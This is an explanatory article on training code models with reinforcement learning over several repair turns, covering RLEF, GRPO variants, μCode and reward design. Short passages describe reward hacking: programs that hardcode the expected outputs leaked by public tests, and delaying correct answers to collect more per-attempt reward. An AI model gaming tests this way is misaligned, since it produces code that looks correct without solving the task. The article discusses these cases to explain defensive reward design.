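# Rewarding Each Repair Attempt: Training Code Models on Test Results over Several Turns

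## How a model is trained to repair its own code

In multi-turn code generation, a language model writes a program, a computer runs it on some tests, and the model reads the results and writes another program. Prompting alone is enough to set this up, but a model can get better at it through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, software scores the model's output and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring output more likely. Scoring the failed attempts is difficult. If the model succeeds on its third program, the algorithm could reward the first two for leading to a success or punish them for failing.

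Each complete program, together with the reasoning the model writes before it, is one *turn* or *attempt*. All the attempts at one problem make up an *episode*. *Execution feedback* is the text returned after a program runs: failed tests, error traces, and timeouts. The experiments mostly use short, self-contained problems, and the model rewrites the entire program at every turn. This is simpler than searching and editing a large codebase, as a coding agent does.

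### One episode, start to finish

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on CodeContests, a set of roughly 13,000 programming competition problems. The models had up to three attempts at each problem, and the appendix includes a dialogue in which the trained 70B model needs all three.

The episode opens with the problem statement. Given two integers $l$ and $r$, the program must find the largest value of $a \bmod b$ (the remainder after dividing $a$ by $b$) over all pairs with $r \ge a \ge b \ge l$. The statement includes a sample input of four cases with their answers. For $l = 8$ and $r = 26$, the answer is 12.

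The best choice is to set $a$ to $r$ and $b$ to the first integer above half of $r$, provided that this $b$ is at least $l$. The model's first program checks that condition correctly, but then prints half of $r$, rounded down, instead of the remainder. The two numbers differ by one whenever $r$ is even. The software runs the program on the *public tests*, whose results the model may read. This problem has only one, the sample from the statement. The program gets three of its four cases right and prints 13 for the case of 8 and 26. So the software sends the model a message with the test's input, the expected output, the program's output, and a request to try again.

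The second program sets $a$ to $r$ and tries every $b$ from $l$ up to $r$. Its answers are correct, but it is too slow. The last case covers the range from 1 to 999,999,999 and would take about two minutes. This time the message contains only the input and a note that execution took too long.

The third program computes the best $b$ without searching and prints the remainder. It passes the public test, which ends the episode. The software runs the *private tests*, a held-out set that the model does not normally see, only after the episode ends. The program passes those too. If it had failed the public test, the turn limit would have ended the episode and the failed program would have been the final answer.

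Gehring and colleagues chose this dialogue as an illustration, so it shows how repair proceeds but not how often it works. A single dialogue also can't show whether the timeout message led the model to the third program or whether the model would have found it on a fresh try anyway.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, vary the loop by showing the model only one failing public test per turn, to imitate competition websites. Even after the program passes the public tests, they prompt the model to re-examine it for cases that the hidden tests might cover.

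### Why there are two sets of tests

The first feedback message in the dialogue contained the complete expected output, four numbers in order. A program that ignored its input and printed those numbers would have passed the public test. If a public pass earned the reward, training would make such programs more common. Gehring and colleagues give this as their first reason for using held-out tests. Their second reason is running time, since the loop runs tests after every attempt and a full suite takes much longer than a few examples.

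Public tests are also few. The problems Gehring and colleagues used to evaluate their models have between one and seven each, with a median of one, so even a program that doesn't special-case the tests can pass them and still be wrong.

Withholding some tests limits what the model can learn from its mistakes within an episode. Gehring and colleagues checked this by giving their trained models feedback from up to 20 tests per problem, including private ones. The 70B model's solve rate on validation problems rose from 37.5% to 40.4%. The 8B model's rose from 17.2% to 18.1% on the validation problems but fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on the test problems, so fuller feedback did not reliably help the smaller model.

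Not all papers use public and private tests in the same way. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), public tests supply both the feedback and the reward, and private tests only measure correctness. Private tests can still reveal a copied answer, but the reward does nothing to discourage copying.

### The loop as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the loop in a standard mathematical form, a Markov decision process: a series of states, in each of which an agent picks an action. The notation of Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, is the cleanest. Let $x$ be the problem statement, $y_t$ the program at turn $t$, and $o_t$ the feedback on it. The state is the history so far,

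$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

the action is the whole program $y_t$, and the observation is the feedback $o_t$. In the example, $s_3$ holds the problem statement, both wrong programs and both error messages. The model is the *policy*, written $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$: the probability of each possible program given that history. (Strictly, the process is only partly observable when private tests affect the reward, since those tests never appear in the history.)

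The *reward* is a number attached to an action. In the plainest version,

$$r_t = R(s_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ passes all tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gehring and colleagues use a variant with penalties. The *return* from turn $t$ adds up the rewards from that turn to the last turn, $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay. In repair, it determines how much credit a failed attempt gets for a later success. Suppose the three programs in the example earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, all three have a return of 1, so the two failures get as much credit as the success. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the returns are 0.16, 0.4 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, they are 0, 0 and 1, so the failures get no credit for the later success.

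A return means little without something to compare it to. Solving an easy problem is unremarkable, while solving a hard one from a bad position is informative. The *value function* supplies the comparison. It is the return to expect from a given state, before the model has written its next program:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right].$$

The *advantage* is how much better a particular program does than that expectation:

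$$A(s, y) = Q(s, y) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s, y)$ is the expected return after writing program $y$ in state $s$. In practice an algorithm has only the episode it sampled, so the observed return $G_t$ stands in for $Q$. If the value function puts the chance of success at 0.3 when the third attempt begins, a success has an advantage of +0.7 and a failure one of −0.3. A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the number.

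### PPO and GRPO

The two algorithms that come up most often differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO divides the probability of an action under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the data, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It also clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to push the policy further than that on one batch of data. PPO usually takes its baseline from a learned value function. For language models, this tends to mean a second network about as large as the first, which needs a similar amount of memory. A language model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so value can be estimated per token or per turn. Gehring and colleagues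 estimate it once per turn and give every token in an attempt the same advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight programs pass, each of the two gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other six gets about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to look beyond a single pass-or-fail reward.

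With several turns, the group can contain either whole episodes or individual attempts. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, compare individual attempts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors, ran 16 episodes of four attempts on each task, and pooled all 64 attempts into one group. Pooling gives the algorithm more attempts to compare, but a first attempt, made with no feedback, then shares a baseline with a fourth attempt that had three rounds of it. A learned value function can in principle adjust for that difference because it takes the history as input.

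### Feedback is text and reward is a number

Feedback and reward are easy to confuse because both usually come from running tests. Feedback is text added to the conversation, where it affects the next program the model writes but doesn't change the model's weights. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the weights, and it need not appear in the model's input. Reward is no longer used after training, but a programmer can still paste in a failed test, and the finished model can respond to it.

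A model can receive feedback at every turn without receiving a reward at every turn, and vice versa. Gehring and colleagues give feedback after each failed attempt but judge correctness only once, at the end of the episode. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse. Their model answers twice, and the basic training objective adds up a correctness reward for both answers. Between the answers, the model reads only a stock instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds, so it has to work out for itself whether the first answer was wrong. "Per-turn signal" can therefore mean either feedback or reward, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

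*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a way to train on the feedback text itself. The model writes a program and the software runs it. The same model then computes how likely each token of that program would have been if the error message had been in its context from the start. A token gets a positive advantage if the error message makes it more likely and a negative one if it makes it less likely. An 8B model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. Most published methods still keep feedback separate from reward, but this is a design choice rather than a requirement.

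### Counting attempts fairly

A model that gets three tries will solve more problems than one that gets one try, even if it ignores the feedback. Comparisons therefore need to account for the number of tries.

The standard measure is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating $n \ge k$ programs for a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over problems:

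$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten programs of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is about 0.53. The measure is generous because it gives the success rate when someone who knows the tests picks the best of the $k$ programs. The gap between one try and many can be large. One model in the same work solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100.

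The *sample budget* is the number of programs a method may generate for one problem. Gehring and colleagues count every turn as a sample, so they compare an episode of up to three attempts with three independent programs. A reader could easily miss this when looking at pass@1 for a multi-turn model, where a single "sample" may be an entire episode. Counting programs measures compute only roughly, because an episode that passes the public tests early uses fewer programs than its budget allows, and a later attempt has to process a longer history than a fresh one.

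### Where the reward can go

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses "outcome supervision" to mean judging the final result of a model's work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) defines "process supervision" as judging each intermediate step of the reasoning. There is dispute over which term describes a test score for a program in the middle of an episode.

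Researchers have rewarded repair attempts in three ways. Gehring and colleagues use a *final-outcome reward*, in which the last program determines a single reward for the episode and the return carries credit or blame back to the earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues and the COBALT work use an *own-result reward*, which scores each attempt only on its own tests. Baronio and colleagues use *later-success credit*, which gives an attempt its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that follow it, so a broken program can still receive some reward if it leads to a good one.

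## Rewarding only the final program

One argument for rewarding only the final program is that the user receives that program and has little use for the failed attempts before it. Gehring and colleagues likewise state their training objective as correct final code, as judged by the private tests.

Rewards for earlier attempts can also let the model score higher without solving more problems. Suppose each attempt earned the share of tests it passed, and the algorithm added up these rewards. An episode that passes half the tests, then three quarters, then all of them would earn 2.25, while a correct first program would earn only 1. Training would then favor delaying the correct program. A single reward at the end does not create this incentive, though a designer can also remove it in other ways, such as discounting later rewards.

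A reward for each attempt can also punish failures that help. In the remainder problem described earlier, the second program gave correct answers but ran too slowly, and the timeout message showed that a faster method was needed. An own-result reward gives that program the same zero as a program that fails every test. *MURPHY* (2025) notes that a failed program may expose an edge case or a runtime error that makes a later correction possible. The paper uses this to argue for later-success credit, but a final-outcome reward also credits such failures whenever the final program succeeds.

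### The reward in RLEF

The founding example is RLEF, short for reinforcement learning from execution feedback, which Gehring and colleagues released in October 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. In the notation used so far, the reward at turn $t$ is

$$R(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

$$r(s_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the episode ends and all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if the episode ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } y_t \text{ contains no valid code.} \end{cases}$$

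"All tests" means public and private tests together. A valid program that fails in the middle of an episode has $r = 0$. There is no discounting, so ignoring the formula's second term, all three programs in the remainder problem have a return of 1. If the second response had contained no valid code, the returns would have been 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Gehring and colleagues added the 0.2 penalty because the model sometimes wrote invalid code in its non-final responses during early experiments.

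The second term is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Here $\rho$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty for a response increases with how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the original one. The usual penalty is a sum over tokens, so the model could reduce it by writing shorter programs. Gehring and colleagues therefore average over the tokens instead. If training has made the tokens of a program twice as likely on average, the penalty is about 0.035, which is small next to the reward for correctness.

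RLEF gives a reward for correctness only once per episode. It also computes an invalid-code penalty and a KL penalty at every turn, but neither depends on whether an intermediate program passes its tests. *MURPHY*'s appendix groups RLEF with methods that typically add up outcome rewards and turn-level rewards, but RLEF fits that description only because of these two penalties.

The first version of Gehring and colleagues' paper may have added to the confusion by defining the advantage as one turn's reward minus the value estimate. Read literally, this formula would give the early attempts no share of the final result. The February 2025 revision corrects it to the full return minus the value estimate.

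### One value estimate per program

RLEF trains with PPO. Its value network starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, and it estimates the value once before each program.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving a problem at the start of the episode, 25% after one failure and 10% after two. With rewards of +1 and −1, the baseline values are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. Subtracting these from the final reward gives the three attempts advantages of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 if the third succeeds, or −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2 if it fails. Attempts in the same episode therefore have different advantages even though they share a final reward, and the model learns most from unlikely successes and least from expected failures.

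The first program still gets a positive advantage in the successful episode, even if it was useless, because the baseline depends only on the situation before the program was written. Over many episodes this error tends to average out, since first attempts that set up a good repair precede successes more often than those that don't. A final-outcome reward relies on this averaging, which takes a lot of data.

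RLEF combines a policy that works token by token with a single advantage per response. Gehring and colleagues report that this hybrid beat purely token-level and purely turn-level designs in early experiments. They also tested the token-level design on the 8B model, estimating a value at every token. All tokens in a program still share the same return, but the baseline changes from token to token, so each token gets its own advantage. This version solved 13.1% of validation problems and 13.7% of test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for the hybrid. The two sets contain only 117 and 165 problems, so the gaps are about five and four problems. The token-level version may have done worse because the chance of success is hard to predict from a partial program, and a noisy baseline makes the updates noisy.

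### Results on CodeContests

With up to three attempts per problem, RLEF raised the test-set solve rate from 10.5% to 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70B model. The older Llama 3.0 8B rose from 3.2% to 12.1%.

The tables in both the 2024 version and the 2025 revision give the 70B model's solve rate as 40.1%, but the text of both gives 38.0% when comparing the model with AlphaCodium, a system that prompts GPT-4 through a hand-designed series of steps. The revision's appendix also gives 38.0%. The difference doesn't affect the comparison, because AlphaCodium solved 29% even with 100 samples per problem, from which it could submit five. The abstract published at ICML replaces the earlier claim of state-of-the-art results with the claim that RLEF outperforms previous work. A summary for general readers on the conference site notes that separate work on reasoning models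 had also brought large gains in coding by then.

Before training, the 8B model solved slightly more problems with three independent tries (11.8%) than with three turns of feedback (10.5%), and the 70B model did about equally well either way. After training, the 8B model solved 16.0% with feedback and 9.7% with independent tries, and the 70B model solved 40.1% and 30.3%. Training had improved the 70B model with or without feedback, but it had improved the 8B model only with feedback. The gains with feedback could have come from using the test results or from learning to vary the attempts. Gehring and colleagues examined this separately by giving the models random feedback.

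The skill carried over to easier problems from other sources. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, the multi-turn solve rate rose from 63.9% to 69.5% for the 8B model and from 75.0% to 80.4% for the 70B model.

The advantage shrinks when the model may generate many programs. With 100 samples per problem and ten submissions, training raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%, a gain of about 4 points compared with almost 13 for a single episode. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the model's output. If so, training worked partly by making the model produce in its first few tries what it could already produce in a hundred.

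### Other ways to train the same skill

Gehring and colleagues compared RLEF with several methods that are simpler or need less compute. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with up to three programs per problem. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Method | 8B validation | 8B test | 70B validation | 70B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.9 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
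| Examples in the prompt | 8.5 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3 | 10.0 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 10.9 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Single-turn learning plus a repair model | 14.8 | 12.6 | – | – |
| RLEF | 17.2 | 16.0 | 37.5 | 40.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning also relied on judging the final program, but it barely changed the validation scores and did not improve the test scores. Gehring and colleagues ran the untrained 70B model for 100 episodes on each training problem, kept the 313,639 episodes that ended in a correct program, and trained models to imitate the last response in each. (Imitating every response worked slightly worse.) Unlike RLEF, this gave the models no failures to learn from. The data also came from a fixed model, so a model in training was never trained on the results of its own new mistakes.

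Single-turn reinforcement learning uses the same training loop but gives the model one try and no feedback. The 8B model's score hardly changed with this training. The 70B model's score rose to 32.9% when it was later allowed three attempts, a little under half the improvement that RLEF produced. Some of RLEF's benefit for the larger model therefore comes from practice on competition problems rather than practice at repair.

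To split writing and repairing programs between two models, Gehring and colleagues collected 1.48 million failed programs from the single-turn training run, paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem, and trained a second 8B model to turn the failed program into the correct one. The correct solution might have nothing in common with the failed program, so the repair model had little opportunity to learn small, specific fixes. It still helped, though less than training one model to do both jobs.

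These comparisons all change the training method or the loop, and none keeps RLEF's loop while changing the reward. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning over several turns works with a final-outcome reward, but not that this reward is better than scoring each attempt.

The training used a lot of compute for its time. Each run took about 20 hours, on 288 Nvidia H100 processors for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model, or roughly 5,800 and 46,000 processor-hours. More than half of the processors generated programs rather than updating weights. The 8B run made 12,000 updates on 256 episodes each, or about three million episodes for fewer than 13,000 problems. A later paper, *MURPHY*, leaves RLEF out of its experiments, citing its compute budget, and uses a simpler final-outcome method as a baseline.

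### GRPO over several turns

That simpler method is GRPO-MT, the multi-turn form of GRPO. The model produces a group of episodes for the same problem. Within an episode, each failed program is followed by feedback and another attempt. Each episode gets one reward, based on its last program. The algorithm applies the usual GRPO formula to these rewards and copies the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote in the episode. It skips feedback tokens, because the model didn't write them and shouldn't learn to. The reward can be pass-or-fail or the share of tests passed. Both count as final-outcome rewards because they score only the last program.

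GRPO-MT takes less compute than PPO, but it assigns credit more coarsely. If two episodes in a group of eight succeed, every attempt in those two has an advantage of about +1.7 and every attempt in the other six has about −0.6. In one successful episode, the first program might have a single wrong boundary, which the second program corrects. In the other, the first program might be based on a complete misreading of the problem, so that the second has to start from scratch. Both first programs get +1.7. A failed episode might begin with a program that is one line away from correct, which the model then abandons for two worse ones, but that first program still gets −0.6.

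*MURPHY* says GRPO-MT's central weakness is that it can't separate informative failures from uninformative ones when their episodes end the same way. RLEF has a milder version of this weakness because its value function adjusts for how promising the situation was before each attempt, whereas GRPO-MT compares everything with the average for the original problem. In both methods, the signal for a single attempt is noisy rather than systematically wrong, and more episodes reduce the noise. How much this matters depends on how many episodes a laboratory can run.

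### When every episode fails

The other difficulty comes from the group baseline, which leaves nothing to learn from a group whose episodes all fail or all succeed. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, work out how often this happens. If each of $n$ episodes succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

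For a hard problem with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of eight and 81% in a group of 32. Small groups therefore waste most of the samples drawn for hard problems. When a group of $n$ contains only one success, dividing by the standard deviation gives that success an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 2.6 in a group of eight, so one lucky program can dominate the update for that problem.

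Researchers often respond by adding partial credit or rewards for intermediate steps, so that failed episodes receive different rewards. Pu and colleagues argue that this mistakes a shortage of samples for a fault in the reward. They instead run more episodes per problem and keep a strict reward of 1 if every hidden test passes at the end and 0 otherwise. They choose the group size by measuring the success rate on the hardest problems and solving the formula for $n$. They also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point and train on each batch of episodes only once.

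They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday digital tasks by writing and running Python code over dozens of steps. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by more than 50 percentage points, completing 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones. These scores put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software repositories. Tasks in both benchmarks are longer and more varied than rewriting a short program, so a single reward at the end might be expected to fail on them.

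The leaderboard position is weaker evidence about the reward than the argument is, because, as Pu and colleagues acknowledge, the entries differ in their underlying models, software and sampling. Their remedy also requires many more episodes as the success rate falls. By their formula, an 80% chance of a useful group takes about 32 episodes at a 5% success rate and about 160 at 1%, and no group size helps with a problem the model never solves. Their claim that a reward for fully correct results "has no proxy to drift toward" goes too far, because passing the hidden tests is itself a proxy for a correct program.

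If every episode in a group fails, switching to a pass-or-fail reward for each attempt still gives no training signal. A fully correct program would have ended its episode in success, so every attempt in the group must also have failed. The signal is missing because the score is all-or-nothing and is compared with a group baseline, and scoring more attempts the same way doesn't make the rewards differ.

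### What laboratories have published

*CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, gives one of the fuller public accounts of this approach. The team trained Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on competition programming, software engineering and mathematics together. Every environment gives a single reward at the end of the episode. The algorithm is close to GRPO-MT, with groups of eight, one advantage per episode and no training on feedback tokens.

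Its competition programming environment supports the repair loop, with feedback on syntax errors, timeouts and wrong outputs, and a reward of +1 for a correct result and −1 otherwise. But in the main training run, the team limited the model to one attempt, after up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. A second environment gives the model the same kind of problem and a command line. The prompt instructs the model to write and run its own tests, and only the solution in its final response counts toward the reward. The model still repairs its code there, but it chooses when to run code and what to test.

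For software engineering tasks, the reward depends on more than test results. If all the hidden tests pass, the reward is 1. If not, the software compares the model's patch with the human one and gives 0 if the similarity is above 0.5 and −1 if it isn't. The model still receives this partial credit only once, at the end of an episode of up to 128 turns. The team says it helped in early experiments, partly because it provides a signal on issues the model can't yet solve.

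*CWM* also addresses the problems of group baselines in its own ways. It drops the division by the standard deviation, so groups with a lone success no longer get extra weight. Later in training, it restricts competition problems to those the model solves between 10% and 70% of the time. By the formula from Pu and colleagues, a group of eight then has at least a 57% chance of containing both a success and a failure. For software issues the model never solved, the team at first put the hidden test in the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. They later removed the hints. This method takes less compute than running hundreds of episodes per problem, but it requires someone to have written a useful hint, or in this case a test.

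Standard GRPO divides each episode's contribution by its length, so a token in a long episode counts for less than a token in a short one. In a repair loop, the long episodes are usually the ones with errors to recover from. Both *CWM* and Pu and colleagues remove this division. The Meta team also found that long episodes fail more often, which would leave most tokens with a negative advantage, so it weights the group average by length.

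*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe released by Amazon, applies several kinds of training in sequence to an open model with 106 billion parameters. One stage trains the model as a coding agent, with a pass-or-fail reward from tests on the final state of the work. That stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8% and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 38.8% to 40.2%. The gains are small partly because the model was already good at these tasks after supervised training that included about 549,000 examples of coding-agent work. Unlike in RLEF, the final-outcome reward here refined an ability that came mostly from imitation.

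Other reports are less specific. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says that its coding rewards draw on test results, checks that existing features still work, and a separate judge that examines the submitted patch. All of these concern the finished work, but listing them isn't enough to reconstruct the reward. Chang and colleagues complain more generally that "the details a team would actually need are the least disclosed". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published comparable recipes for their leading coding models, so it isn't publicly known whether those models learned from rewards for the final outcome, for each attempt, or both.

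## Rewarding each attempt for its own result

When only the final outcome is rewarded, the algorithm must learn over many episodes which early attempts helped. This is hard to avoid in many tasks, such as chess, where a single move has no score of its own. In a repair loop, every attempt is a complete program, so the software can run all the tests on it immediately. Jain and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues in the COBALT work, conclude that there is no need to trace credit from one turn to another.

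Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with three attempts at a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome. The first program compares the first letter with the last, so it wrongly accepts "abca" and "test". The second compares the first letter with the whole string reversed, which fixes both errors but wrongly rejects "bob". The third correctly compares the whole string with its reverse. An own-result reward gives these programs 0, 0 and 1. The model could have written the correct program on the first turn, and it could still write it after any number of failures.

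### One-step recoverability

Jain and colleagues formalize this observation as *one-step recoverability*, a property they published in February 2025 and presented at ICML that year. The property concerns the advantage of an attempt under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the policy that earns the most reward possible. An asterisk marks quantities that assume the model will follow $\pi^*$ from then on.

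Their derivation starts from the fact that the tests judge a program without looking at the attempts before it. The reward is therefore $R(x, y_t)$, a function of the problem and the program only. They set the optimal value of writing $y_t$ equal to this reward, and the optimal value of the state equal to the best reward that any program could earn:

$$A^*(s_t, y_t) = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t) = R(x, y_t) - \max_{y'} R(x, y').$$

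With rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage is always between −1 and 0. If the problem has a solution, a correct program has an advantage of 0 and a failed one has an advantage of −1. A bad attempt loses at most one unit of reward, because a perfect model would get the next attempt right.

The formal definition in the February 2025 version requires only $A^* \le 1$, which is true of every task because no action has a higher expected return than the optimal policy. The property is informative only with a lower limit, which the proof that follows also needs. Chen and colleagues include one, stating the property as $-1 \le A^* \le 0$.

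The derivation also leaves out the reward from later attempts. This is harmless if the episode runs for a fixed number of turns and every attempt collects its own reward, because a perfect model earns the same from the later turns whatever it writes now, and the two future terms cancel. In Jain and colleagues' setup, the episode stops once a program passes the public tests. A wrong program followed by a right one then earns $\gamma$ instead of 1, so the one-turn delay reduces the reward by only $1 - \gamma$. A program that passes the public tests but fails the private ones loses the full 1 because it ends the episode with no reward, and so does a failure on the last turn. All of these losses stay within the same limits, so the property holds even though the formula is not exact.

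### Why recoverability makes imitation easier

The property makes it possible to use *imitation learning*, in which a model copies an expert's actions instead of discovering good actions from rewards. Imitation has a known weakness. A model that copies an expert driver will eventually drift toward the edge of the road, where the expert never went, and it has no examples of how to get back.

Suppose a model departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on each of $T$ turns. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every turn that follows. A mistake on the first turn then loses $T$ units of reward, a mistake on the second loses $T - 1$, and so on, so the expected loss is about $\varepsilon T^2 / 2$. If each mistake loses at most one unit, the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon T$. Over ten turns, that is $10\varepsilon$ instead of $55\varepsilon$. Over three turns, the usual limit in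 these experiments, it is $3\varepsilon$ instead of $6\varepsilon$, so the benefit is modest.

Jain and colleagues prove a version of this for their training method. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(T(\varepsilon + \delta_N)\big).$$

$J$ is a policy's expected return, $\varepsilon$ measures the gap between the expert and the best policy the model could represent, and $\delta_N$ is an average error from learning in rounds (the regret), which tends to shrink with more rounds.

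The proof starts with the performance difference lemma, a standard identity that expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of advantages, one for each turn, in the states that the learner reaches. Recoverability caps the size of each advantage at 1. The gap then depends on how far the learner's choices are from the expert's in those states, and a 2011 result about an algorithm called DAgger bounds that distance. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what it should have done in each state it reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

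Imitation also needs an expert, which is usually a person or a stronger model. In code generation, the expert can be a search that generates many programs and keeps the one that scores best.

The theorem describes how errors grow with the number of turns but doesn't predict a score. The expert in the proof writes one particular program, so a model that writes a different correct program counts as disagreeing with it. This makes $\varepsilon$ large for any real model, so the bound easily exceeds an episode's maximum reward of 1.

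### μCode, step by step

Jain and colleagues built a training method called μCode on this analysis. It uses no reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model, which they call the generator, attempts every training problem over up to three turns. The software records each history, the program that followed it, and whether that program was correct.
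2. These records join a pool with the records from earlier rounds.
3. A second model of the same size, the *verifier*, learns from the pool to predict which programs are correct. It reads only the problem and one program, never the history.
4. For each problem, the verifier scores every program in the pool. The highest-scoring one, $y^\star$, becomes the expert's answer.
5. The software goes through all the recorded histories for that problem and replaces whatever the model wrote next with $y^\star$.
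6. The generator trains to imitate these relabeled examples.

In the palindrome example, the pool would hold three histories: the problem alone, the problem with one failed program and its feedback, and the problem with two failed programs and their feedback. All three get the same target, the program that compares the string with its reverse. The target doesn't depend on what the earlier failures were, so a model could in principle learn it without reading the feedback. This follows from the theory, in which the best program depends only on the problem. The history can still help, since a nearly correct program in the context can make the target easier to produce.

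The verifier learns from pairs of programs for the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y^+) - R_\phi(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $R_\phi$ is the verifier's score, $y^+$ the correct program, $y^-$ the incorrect one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 if the correct program leads by 2. Only the order of the programs matters, not the absolute scores. Jain and colleagues also tried training the verifier to label each program as right or wrong, and this ranked programs less well.

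The finished system can also use the verifier. At each turn the generator writes five programs, and the software ranks those that pass the public test first, using the verifier to break ties. It adds the selected program and its feedback to the history before the next turn. A three-turn episode can use 15 programs, so these scores aren't comparable with those of a model that writes one program per turn.

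### μCode's results

In the February 2025 version, Jain and colleagues trained Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested the models on 500 other MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval. The ICML version adds CodeContests problems. They mainly compare their method with Multi-STaR, which trains a model to imitate the untrained model's successful episodes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one program per turn.

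| Method | 1B MBPP | 1B HumanEval | 8B MBPP | 8B HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one turn | 36.5 | 28.0 | 52.1 | 59.8 |
| Untrained, up to three turns | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR, up to three turns | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode, up to three turns | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

μCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four columns, but it beat the untrained model with the same three turns in only two. The 1B model fell from 38.9% to 37.9% on MBPP, and the 8B model fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. The second figure is below even the untrained model's score with a single try. The fall amounts to about four problems, so it may be noise, but the 1.9-point lead over Multi-STaR for the 1B model on HumanEval is only about three. The clearest gain is the 8B model's 3.4 points on MBPP, or 17 problems, on the benchmark that supplied the training data.

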